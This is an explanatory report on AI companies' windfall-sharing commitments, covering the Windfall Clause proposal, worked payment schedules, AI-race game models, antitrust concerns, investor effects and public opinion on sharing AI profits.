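# Why companies would promise to share windfall profits from AI, and what would make the promise hold

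## What a windfall-sharing commitment is

A windfall-sharing commitment is a company's promise, made before it has the money, to pass part of any extraordinary gain to people other than its shareholders. This report covers gains from artificial intelligence (AI). The promise can be a contract, a rule in the company's founding documents, a transfer of shares or only a public statement, and some of these are much easier to break than others.

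Suppose an AI company with an annual profit of $5 billion signs a contract to give a charity one fifth of any annual profit above $1 trillion. The company owes nothing this year and quite possibly never will. But if it earns $1.5 trillion in a year, it owes a fifth of the extra $500 billion, or $100 billion. The company is the signatory. Its annual profit passing $1 trillion is the trigger, the measured event that makes payment due. The one fifth is the pledged share, written τ (tau).

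A windfall, in this context, is profit or growth in company value far beyond what successful companies normally achieve. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the proposal from which most later discussion starts, suggested a threshold of annual profit equal to at least 1% of gross world product, the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). For 2026, that is about $1.26 trillion, based on the world product of $126.3 trillion forecast in the International Monetary Fund's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026). *The Windfall Clause* found no company in history whose profits had reached that share of the world economy.

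They thought a windfall of this size was unlikely but not implausible. If AI systems come to do most of the work that people now do for wages, income will move from workers to the owners of companies. And if AI markets favour large companies, as many digital markets have, that income may go to the owners of only a few. They presented both as possibilities on which economists disagree. Companies can make the promise without settling that disagreement, because it falls due only if the windfall arrives.

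### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, suggested a "windfall clause" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wanted a form of cooperation that could begin long before anyone built machines far more capable than people. He started from a "common good principle", under which such machines should serve all of humanity. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises, starting early helps because parties agree more easily while none of them knows who stands to gain most.

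Bostrom meant his clause to show that a commercial company could accept the principle. Profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, would go to shareholders as usual. Everything above it would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral standard. He expected adoption to cost companies almost nothing, since any given company was so unlikely to reach the ceiling. He extended the idea to states. If one country's GDP passed some very high fraction of the world's, say 90%, the excess would go to everyone. He added that the guarantee had value only to the extent that people could trust the commitments, a condition that later writers have discussed more than the proposal itself.

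Bostrom's colleagues liked the clause but did little with it. In *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, O'Keefe said that legal doubts had held them back, mainly about whether directors may commit so much of their shareholders' money. He studied that question as an intern at Bostrom's institute in the summer of 2018 and concluded that American corporate law allows such a commitment. The full report followed in 2020, with Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe as co-authors. By then O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which also helped fund the report.

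The capitalised term "Windfall Clause" now refers to the binding contract that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. An AI company signs it with a "distributor", an organisation that will receive the money and spend it for the general good. O'Keefe and colleagues point to a more modest example in American local governments that subsidise sports arenas. These governments sometimes write a "windfall clause" into the contract, so that the public shares in the proceeds if the owner later sells the team for an exceptional price. OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns and Anthropic's later Public Benefit Fund are similar to the Windfall Clause, though neither copies its terms.

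### How much a signatory would owe

The paper's illustrative schedule of payments works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its band. Profit here means the combined income of the parent company and its subsidiaries before income tax. The table shows the schedule, the bands converted into dollars using the IMF's figure for 2026, and the payment for a company that earns $2 trillion.

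| Annual profit as a share of world product | The same band in 2026 dollars | Share due on profit within the band | Due on a profit of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $126 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.263 trillion | 1% | $11.4 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.263 trillion to $12.63 trillion | 20% | $147.4 billion |
| 10% to 100% | above $12.63 trillion | 50% | $0 |

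The company's profit equals about 1.6% of world product, so it reaches the third band. It pays nothing on the first $126 billion, 1% on the next $1.137 trillion, and 20% on the remaining $737 billion. The payment is the sum, across all bands, of each band's pledged share τ times the profit inside that band. The total is $158.8 billion, or 7.9% of the year's profit. That is huge by the standards of philanthropy, and it leaves the company with more than $1.8 trillion before tax.

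The 1% rate is roughly what a typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate. Apple's profits in 2018 came to about 0.06% of world product, which would have put it in the first band, where a company pays nothing. The paper placed only one existing company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, in a higher band. The 1% band was meant to get a signatory used to paying, and to leave evidence that it intended to be bound, well before the sums grew large.

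Under Bostrom's version, with a ceiling of $1 trillion, the same company would give $1 trillion of a $2 trillion profit to humanity, more than six times as much. But its shareholders would gain nothing from any money it made above the ceiling, and its managers would have little reason to earn that money, or to report it as profit if they did. O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted a signatory always to be better off with higher profits. Under their schedule, the rate jumps to 20% when profits reach 1% of world product, but the total owed rises smoothly because the 20% applies only to profits above that threshold.

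Measuring profits against world product makes the threshold rise as the economy grows, but leaves some room for dispute over how to define world product. The figure of $126.3 trillion converts national incomes at market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes a total of $222.8 trillion, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Measured against the larger figure, the same $2 trillion profit stays in the second band, and the payment falls from $158.8 billion to $17.8 billion. A contract would have to specify which measure of world product to use as well as the percentages.

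The numbers were all tentative. O'Keefe said in the interview that he would be "very surprised" if this schedule turned out to be right, and he was already leaning towards a trigger based on the company's market value.

### How it differs from a tax, a gift, a pledge and a bonus

A commitment with brackets resembles a tax, and O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that one of the questions he heard most often was why governments should not simply tax the windfall. A legislature can impose a tax without the company's consent, and can raise or repeal it later. The money goes to one country's treasury and mostly benefits that country's residents. A windfall-sharing commitment needs the company's consent, and its money can go anywhere, including to countries with no AI industry to tax. It does not exempt the company from taxes, because a private contract cannot override tax law. O'Keefe and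 his co-authors suggested that a well-designed, broadly legitimate global tax might replace the obligation, but admitted that it would be very difficult to write a test for such a tax into the contract in advance. They also conceded that a tax passed by an elected legislature usually has the better claim to legitimacy. They argued for the commitment largely because a handful of companies might sign one long before governments agreed on a worldwide tax.

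In ordinary corporate giving, by contrast, directors decide what to give only after seeing the year's results, and they may decide otherwise the next year. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made enormous profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. This was a kind of windfall sharing, but the company had promised nothing beforehand, so nobody could have demanded the money if it had not offered. Google came closer to a windfall-sharing commitment when it filed to go public in 2004. It announced that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and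 it followed through the next year. But this promise did not depend on profits being unusually large.

A founder's personal pledge covers only the founder's own wealth, whereas a commitment by the company comes out of all the shareholders' returns. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to donate more than half of their wealth, but the pledge has no legal force. The Founders Pledge legally binds technology entrepreneurs to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. If a founder owns a tenth of a company and gives away half of that, charity receives a twentieth of the company's value and the other shareholders keep everything they had.

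A bonus scheme pays staff for their work, usually out of ordinary results, and the company counts it as a labour cost. Stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, resemble the Windfall Clause in that they cost little when the company grants them and can become immensely valuable. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005 that brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. But options reward insiders for building the company, while the Windfall Clause is meant to benefit people outside it. A promise to employees can still count as a windfall-sharing commitment if the company fixes it in advance and ties it to extraordinary gains from AI rather than to a good year.

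### Who could receive the money

The 2020 report left the choice of recipients open and sketched three kinds of distributor. The first is a fund in which experts, like those at a large charitable foundation, make grants to the projects that do most for human welfare. The second is a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Since a single trust with eight billion beneficiaries would be hard to run, O'Keefe suggested one for every 100,000 people or so, or about 80,000 trusts. The third is an oversight body that finances teams applying AI to the United Nations' development goals.

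The money could also go to a narrower group. One proposed use of the clause is "unemployability insurance" for people who lose their jobs to automation through no fault of their own. A company could instead name the citizens of one country, or its own employees. The amount each person receives depends heavily on the size of the group. The $158.8 billion from the worked example would come to about $20 each if it were split equally among eight billion people.

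### Why sign, and why believe it

Executives need a reason to promise away money that their company could keep. O'Keefe and his co-authors pointed to public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile government action. Everyone else needs a reason to think the company will pay. O'Keefe's group argued that American courts would enforce a well-drafted clause, but acknowledged that a company with profits large enough to trigger it might also be powerful enough to avoid paying. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a paper that models competition between AI developers, identifies two similar problems among the companies themselves. Each must want to join regardless of who else has, and each must trust the others to keep their promises.

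Promises to share a windfall are hard to believe because they cost little to make now but may be worth breaking once they fall due. This is a commitment problem. When it signs, the company weighs a small expected cost against benefits that begin at once. By the time the windfall arrives, it has already enjoyed many of those benefits but still owes the money. If the windfall above the trigger is W, keeping the promise costs τ × W, and a purely self-interested company will pay only if breaking the promise would cost it at least as much, whether through the courts, lost staff and customers, or government action. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year under their schedule. Discounted at 10% a year and weighted by that 1% chance, the whole obligation costs the company about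 $650 million on the day it signs. If the windfall arrives, breaking the promise would save the company about $488 billion in 2060 alone.

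## When signing pays for a company and its executives

Leaving rivals aside for now, a company gains by signing if its expected benefits exceed its expected payment. The expected payment is the chance of a windfall, times the pledged share τ, times the amount of the windfall above the trigger. If a company pledges 20% and has a 2% chance of a windfall $5 trillion above the trigger, its expected payment is 0.02 × 0.2 × $5 trillion, or $20 billion. At a 50% chance, it is $500 billion.

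A payment due later costs a company less in today's money, because it can invest the money in the meantime. Neither figure includes this discount. At the 10% annual rate that O'Keefe and colleagues used, $20 billion due in 20 years costs about $3 billion today. If the 50% chance is only two years away, the $500 billion still costs $413 billion. A company that waits until the windfall is close and likely therefore pays almost 140 times as much for the same promise.

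The benefits do not grow in the same way. Suppose signing is worth $500 million a year to the company for ten years, through easier hiring, loyal customers and fewer fights with politicians. Those benefits are worth about $3.1 billion today, which just covers the cost of signing early but less than 1% of the cost of signing late. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the expected cost in their 2060 example, about $650 million, with the donations of Gilead Sciences, the drug company that gave more than any other in 2015. The cost was about 60% higher than Gilead's donations that year.

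Signing has a lower expected cost when a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that managers who look after their shareholders should therefore be less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely, so the companies most willing to sign will tend to be those least likely to pay. They suggest that companies closer to a windfall might pledge a smaller share. But to keep the expected cost at $20 billion when the chance of a windfall is 50%, the pledged share would have to fall from 20% to 0.8%. The public would then receive $40 billion from a $5 trillion windfall, instead of $1 trillion.

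The promise, estimated to cost $20 billion at signing, costs the full $1 trillion once the windfall arrives, which is when the company has the most reason to break it.

### What the executives stand to gain

Executives decide whether to sign but bear only a small part of the cost. A hired chief executive who owns 0.1% of the company bears about $3 million of the $3 billion, and will probably have left before the payment is due. But the praise, easier recruitment and better relations with government come while the executive is still in the job. An executive may therefore sign a promise that is a poor bargain for shareholders.

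Executives can also have personal reasons to refuse a promise that would benefit the company. If there is an even chance of a windfall in two years, a founder who owns a tenth of the company personally bears about $41 billion of the promise's cost. An executive whose pay depends on this year's share price may refuse a promise that would repay shareholders over a decade if investors are likely to push the price down the day it is announced.

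Some executives also want the public to have the money, so a donation is not a pure loss to them. The size of the loss matters a great deal once the company has rivals.

### Signing when rivals are racing

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack (2021), adds a windfall promise to an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several firms compete to build a transformative AI system, and precautions slow them down. Each firm's capability is how fast it could develop the system without precautions. Each firm also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins.

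If there is a disaster, every firm gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a firm thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At e = 0.8, a firm considers losing to a rival 80% as bad as a disaster. Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the next firm.

The leader can stay ahead only if its safety is low enough that the follower doesn't gain by cutting corners to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s and has a lead of Δ, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The follower prefers to stay behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so s can be at most Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses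 Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.375, and the race ends in disaster 62.5% of the time.

There is some behavioural evidence for this pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain their decisions. An idealised game cannot settle how a company's board would behave, but the experiment suggests that the follower's temptation does not arise only in mathematical models.

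Suppose every firm promises to donate a share τ of the prize if it wins. Bova and colleagues introduce a second kind of enmity, donation enmity (e_wc), which measures how bad a firm considers the donations compared with a disaster. A firm values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps if e_wc = 0, and no more than one that is destroyed if e_wc = 1.

The winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and values the donated part at τ(1 − e_wc). Added together, these come to

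λ_π = 1 − τe_wc.

This is what victory is still worth to the winner after the donation. A loser values the part that the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − e) and the donated part at τ(1 − e_wc), just as the winner does. The difference between winning and losing is therefore (1 − τ)e, where before it was e. Divided by the new value of victory, it becomes e multiplied by

λ_e = (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc).

λ_e is the fraction of the original enmity, e, that still drives the race. The other factor, λ_π, reduces the payoffs of winner and loser alike, so it doesn't change how they compete. The leader's safety becomes Δ/(λ_e e), again capped at 1.

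In the same race as before, with half the prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.2, λ_π is 0.9 and λ_e is about 0.56. This lowers the effective enmity from 0.8 to about 0.44. The table shows the result, with a larger pledge for comparison.

| | No promise | Half pledged | About 68% pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.375 | 0.675 | 1 |
| Chance of disaster | 62.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.375 | about 0.61 | about 0.86 |
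| Loser's expected payoff | 0.075 | about 0.34 | about 0.61 |

With half the prize pledged, the winner gives up a tenth of the value of winning, but its chance of survival rises from 37.5% to 67.5%. It would do even better with a pledge of about 68%, the lowest that makes the race fully safe. A larger pledge would cost the winner more money without making the race any safer.

### Who would rather not sign

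A leader that is already safe gains nothing from making the race safer. Suppose its lead is 0.9 and enmity is still 0.8. It can take every precaution and still win, for a payoff of 1. Under the half pledge, its payoff falls to 0.9, while the loser's rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A leader close to full safety gains only from a small pledge. If its safety without a promise is 0.95, it will accept a pledge of up to a quarter of the prize, but the half pledge would leave it worse off.

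Bova and colleagues therefore distinguish between an early promise, which firms sign before anyone knows who is ahead, and a late one, which they sign once everyone knows. They model the early promise in its extreme form, where firms pledge the whole prize. No firm then has a reason to race, so all of them choose full safety and each gets 1 − e_wc. In the paper's standard case, with two firms and enmity of 0.5, firms prefer this to no promise as long as their donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. The limit rises with more competitors, higher enmity and closer capabilities, because a race without the promise is then so dangerous that firms have little to lose by signing. With enough competitors, a firm will sign even if it would rather see a rival win than see the prize donated.

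The limit on donation enmity is often higher for late promises. A leader that is not yet fully safe will find some pledge acceptable if its donation enmity is no more than 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety without a promise. This limit is always above one half and is about 0.73 in the worked example. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that sign early will rarely want to leave once they learn where they stand, although the leader may want to negotiate a smaller pledge.

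That conclusion is too optimistic when the leader is far ahead. In the standard case, each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the gap between two firms is at least 0.5 about 56% of the time. In those cases the leader is fully safe without the promise, and would be better off leaving unless it valued the donations as highly as its own money. If enmity rises to 0.8 and the maximum capability falls to 1, the leader is fully safe without the promise in only 4% of cases. An early promise is therefore most stable in a close and dangerous race, and least stable when one company is far ahead and so most likely to owe the money.

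The model also leaves out what happens after the race, when a winner that has avoided disaster can break its promise and keep the whole prize. If rivals expect this, the pledge won't make them race less hard, and safety in the worked example falls back from 0.675 to 0.375. The leader's expected payoff also falls, from 0.61 to 0.375. Companies in a dangerous race therefore have a selfish reason to make the promise hard to break, as long as they do so before the race ends.

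### How far to trust the race model

Everything above assumes that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. If a company could make trillions from, say, software that does office work without endangering anyone's survival, the promise would no longer improve safety. An early promise would still work as insurance, since each firm would give up part of its winnings if it won in return for a less painful defeat. But firms would be harder to persuade. In the standard case, the highest donation enmity they would accept falls from about 0.4 towards 0.25 as the danger disappears.

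For simplicity, the model also assumes that there is one winner, each firm chooses its level of safety once, a disaster hurts all firms equally, and all firms feel the same about the donations. Bova and colleagues list several winners and repeated negotiation as future work.

Two newer models support a similar conclusion in different ways. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) considers two developers deciding when to deploy a powerful system. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the potential harm doesn't affect a developer's choice between going first and going second. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each developer $1 trillion. If the second developer gets nothing, both will want to go first once the prize reaches $125 billion, although together they would break even only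 at $625 billion. Guaranteeing the second developer 40% of the prize raises the point at which both want to go first to $625 billion.

Tan suggests using a windfall clause to guarantee that share. But the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed pays the public, so the runner-up benefits only as far as it cares about the causes that receive the money. The older model represents this limit as donation enmity, which Tan's formula leaves out.

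*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three AI laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the baseline, the prize for commercial leadership makes up half of the industry's final value, and racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan reduces the prize to a quarter of that value and keeps the other inputs the same, the chance falls to about 49%. Gan did not simulate a windfall promise, but one that takes enough away from the winner should also reduce the risk. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the inputs are illustrative. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe to begin with, competition for the prize accounts for less than half of the extra risk, on Gan's average estimate.

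### A promise that binds only if everyone signs

A company that signs alone gives up part of any windfall, while its rivals keep all of theirs and still benefit from any extra safety. Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, an agreement that binds each party only if all the named parties sign. A company would owe money only if it earned a windfall and all its competitors had joined. It could then sign without fear of being the only one bound, and would only have to decide whether it prefers a world in which every company has promised to one in which none has.

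But one refusal releases everyone. A leader that is already safe has good reason to refuse, and so does a company that hopes to win investors from the others. More competitors make the race more dangerous and the promise more valuable, but then more companies have to sign. The contract could name only the largest companies, but then a newcomer or a foreign laboratory could stay outside.

Gan's simulation of a related promise, to slow down, gives an idea of what a few willing companies could achieve without the rest. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace that would suit all of them best, the other two slow down only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement they would get if all three slowed to that pace.

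### The antitrust problem

An assurance contract is an agreement between competitors, so antitrust law applies to it. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, American courts generally condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market, whatever their merits. Other agreements are unlawful only if they restrain trade unreasonably. Good intentions are a weak defence. When a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competition on price would be unsafe, the Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws.

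AI companies have already faced this problem. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

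A joint promise to donate profits looks safer under antitrust law than a joint slowdown, because it doesn't involve setting prices or holding back products. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, has accepted that companies can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition. They also found a precedent in the "5 percent club" of the 1960s and 1970s, an informal group of leading American companies that each gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity.

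The 5 percent club, however, was not trying to change how its members competed. In the race models, a windfall promise is valuable because it makes companies willing to go more slowly. If companies advertised the promise on those grounds, the subscribers' lawyers could bring much the same complaint against it. A version that paid the losing companies, as Tan's formula implies, would be even riskier, because rivals who share one another's winnings come close to dividing up a market.

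If each company makes its own promise, regardless of what the others do, the promises raise fewer antitrust problems, but each company loses the assurance that the others will do the same, which made the contract attractive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes a similar distinction about OpenAI's old pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. It says that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but that courts might see the full pledge, which includes assisting the other project, as an agreement to restrict output. It adds that companies do not break antitrust law when they pause because the law requires it.

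The safest way for companies to make a joint promise is therefore to involve the government. The subscribers in the September suit say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Informal backing from the White House may not be enough. Later in September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about safety checks. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

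### Whether investors would go elsewhere

If only some companies sign, investors may prefer those that don't. Suppose 60% of the value of a company's shares comes from the possibility of a windfall, and the company pledges 20% of any windfall. Its shares are worth 12% less than those of an otherwise identical rival, so it must issue about 14% more of them to raise the same amount. AI companies need a great deal of capital, so a disadvantage of this size could allow the companies that refused to sign to win.

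O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They suggest paying in shares or share options, but that alone does not reduce what investors give up.

Signing early, while a windfall is still unlikely, is a better answer, at least for a while. If the expected cost is $3 billion and the company is worth $500 billion, the promise lowers the value of its shares by 0.6%, which investors may hardly notice. But the discount grows as a windfall becomes more likely, which may be when the company needs its largest investments. An assurance contract that took effect only if named rivals also signed would remove those rivals' advantage, though investors could still turn to a company outside the agreement.

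The promise could also make some projects not worth pursuing. For example, a project might earn 15% a year before tax, in a company that pays 21% in tax and has pledged 20% of profits at that level. If the company cannot deduct the donation, its shareholders keep less than 9%, and they may want 10% to take the risk. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause affects only extreme profits, which make up little of a company's present value, and that less innovation may be acceptable when the public bears many of its dangers. In the race models, the main purpose of the promise is to make winning less attractive. An investor and a safety researcher could therefore agree about how a windfall promise affects a company's drive to win but disagree about whether to sign it.

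### If the chief executive controls the donations

Having to give money away may not make winning less attractive to a chief executive who chooses where the money goes, although the race model assumes it does. Take a founder who owns a tenth of a company with a $5 trillion windfall. Without a promise, the founder's share of the windfall is $500 billion. A 20% pledge reduces that to $400 billion, but the founder may also direct $1 trillion in donations. The founder can't spend the donations on personal luxuries but can use them to fund favourite political and social causes, which may be nearly as good as owning the money for someone that rich. A hired executive with a 0.1% stake has even more to gain, because their share falls from $5 billion to $4 billion while the donations are still $1 trillion.

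Rivals will see a company's donations differently than its own executives do. The half pledge in the worked example made the race safer because winner and loser felt the same about the donations. Suppose instead that the winning executive values donated money as highly as the company's own money, while the losers dislike the winner's causes as much as they dislike the winner's victory. The effective enmity is then 0.8, the same as with no promise, and safety stays at 0.375. If the losers think the donations are as bad as a disaster, the promise makes the race more dangerous, raising effective enmity to 0.9 and lowering safety to 0.33.

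O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their clause so that a separate distributor, rather than the company's executives, would spend the money. They list ways to control the distributor, including elections for some of the people in charge, published reasons for major decisions and a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries. But they also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign, and they report that American courts seem untroubled when managers direct corporate gifts to their own "pet charities". Board oversight would stop the worst abuses, but probably little else if the founder controls most of the votes.

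A stronger reply is for every company to name the same recipients before anyone has won. Losers then know that the money will reach the same people whichever company pays it, and no executive gains control of a fund by winning. But this would make the promise less appealing to some of the executives who have to sign it, since control over the money may have been part of what attracted them.

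## Public opinion, customers and investors

In the earlier example, signing a promise was worth $500 million a year to a company, partly through loyal customers and fewer fights with politicians. The real figure depends on how much public hostility costs an AI company, and how much of that cost a promise would remove.

Most Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 71% held this view, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more jobs (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Of all respondents, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

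Workers are also less hopeful than business leaders about their own prospects. In a Milken Institute and Harris poll reported by Fortune (2026), 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers.

### How hostility becomes a cost

Customers can leave, but many people who distrust AI companies still use their products. In a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 49% used chatbots, 40% thought AI would harm society and 59% distrusted the companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Someone who gives up one chatbot can easily pick another, so a company loses sales mainly when the public singles it out. A promise to share profits would keep those customers only if they were leaving because of who gets the money.

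People who aren't a company's customers can still stop it from building a data centre. Klaus and MacCarthy report in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects in 2025, worth $156 billion in potential investment. That is an average of $3.25 billion each. If a company has already spent that much on a site and could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, a one-year delay costs it $325 million.

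A windfall promise would do little to reduce opposition to data centres. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building them. Half of the opponents mentioned the effect on resources and 22% mentioned quality of life, but only 15% mentioned energy costs and 14% a negative view of AI itself. At about $20 a person, the payment in the first worked example would bring a town of 10,000 people $200,000, which is unlikely to change the minds of residents worried about their water supply. A smaller sum paid directly to the town would probably do more.

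Hostility can also lower the price a company gets when it sells shares, because buyers allow for lawsuits, delays and unfriendly laws. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to raise $50 billion by selling 5% of itself. If buyers value it 4% lower, it has to sell about 5.2%, and the extra shares cost the existing owners about $2 billion. A promise could reduce the discount buyers apply, but it would also cost shareholders money, 0.6% of the company's value in the earlier example of a $3 billion promise. It would raise the share price only if it reduced the discount by more than it cost. Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund ahead of its share sale, which fits this motive but doesn't prove it.

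Politicians can win votes by attacking an industry whose profits few voters expect to share. Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that "moguls" such as Musk, Altman and Amodei should not be the only ones to benefit. Both parties have also faced voters angry that data centres may raise their utility bills, according to Datoc and Green's *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* (2026).

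A promise to share gains is most useful against this kind of attack because it addresses the complaint directly. It can also backfire, since once a company has accepted that the public deserves 5%, a politician can ask why the share shouldn't be 50%.

### What people want done with the money

Sharing AI profits is popular in principle. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that polls Americans about how companies should behave, found that 65% thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Support was 75% among Democrats, 62% among Republicans and 57% among independents. Most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, though the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership and transfers of shares.

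Support remains high when the proposal is much more drastic. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults in June about requiring AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* reports 69% support. Support was still 64% when respondents learned that Sanders was behind the plan, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026).

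People may agree with a proposal without caring much about it. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could pick any of seven requests to policymakers. The most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, got 39.9%. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. The two Verasight polls describe different policies, so they aren't strictly comparable, but 39.9% is probably a better guide to how many people would press for a share.

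Opponents of a real proposal would also argue against it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey that allowed for this by giving respondents arguments for and against 79 economic policies. CSAIP, which both develops and polls on such policies, concluded that anxiety about losing work was growing but that people had reached no consensus about what to do.

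Most of these questions are about requiring companies to pay. A voter who wants a tax may not be satisfied with a company's promise, particularly if the company would pay nothing until its profits reach $1 trillion.

### Whether goodwill protects a company

Research on other industries gives a rough idea of what goodwill is worth. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), the economist David Baron used the term "private politics" for campaigns that try to change a company's conduct without going through government. He and Daniel Diermeier modelled such a campaign in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007). In their model, an activist group makes a demand, offers a reward such as praise if the company agrees, and threatens harm if it refuses. In simplified terms, the company gives in if the demand costs less than the expected harm plus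 the value of the reward.

A company can avoid becoming a target by acting before a campaign starts. But activists prefer targets that are likely to give in, so a company with a reputation for conceding may face more demands. The model also suggests that pressure has limits. If a campaign threatens $2 billion of harm and offers no reward, the company won't agree to terms it expects to cost $3 billion. It may still sign a weaker version that costs $1 billion, or one it thinks it can escape.

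Researchers measure the harm by comparing a company's share price after a protest with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. Brayden King and Sarah Soule's *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007) found falls of about 0.4% to 1% after protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), which covered boycotts from 1990 to 2005, linked each day of national press coverage to a fall of nearly 1%. This suggests that publicity does more damage than lost sales. But *The Financial Impact of Boycotts and Threats of Boycott* (1997), by Koku, Akhigbe and Springer, found that the shares of targeted companies rose slightly on average across 54 boycotts and threats.

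For a company worth $500 billion, a lasting fall of 0.4% to 1% in its value is a loss of $2 billion to $5 billion. A windfall promise that made one such protest 10 percentage points less likely would be worth $200 million to $500 million. That is well below the promise's $3 billion cost in the example, so the promise would have to prevent several protests or bring other benefits to be worthwhile.

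Goodwill might also reduce the damage from a scandal. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies from 1993 to 2003, in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (2009). Share prices held up better at companies with a record of helping society at large, but treating trading partners well gave no such protection. A promise to share profits with the public is closer to helping society at large, so it might give a signatory some protection.

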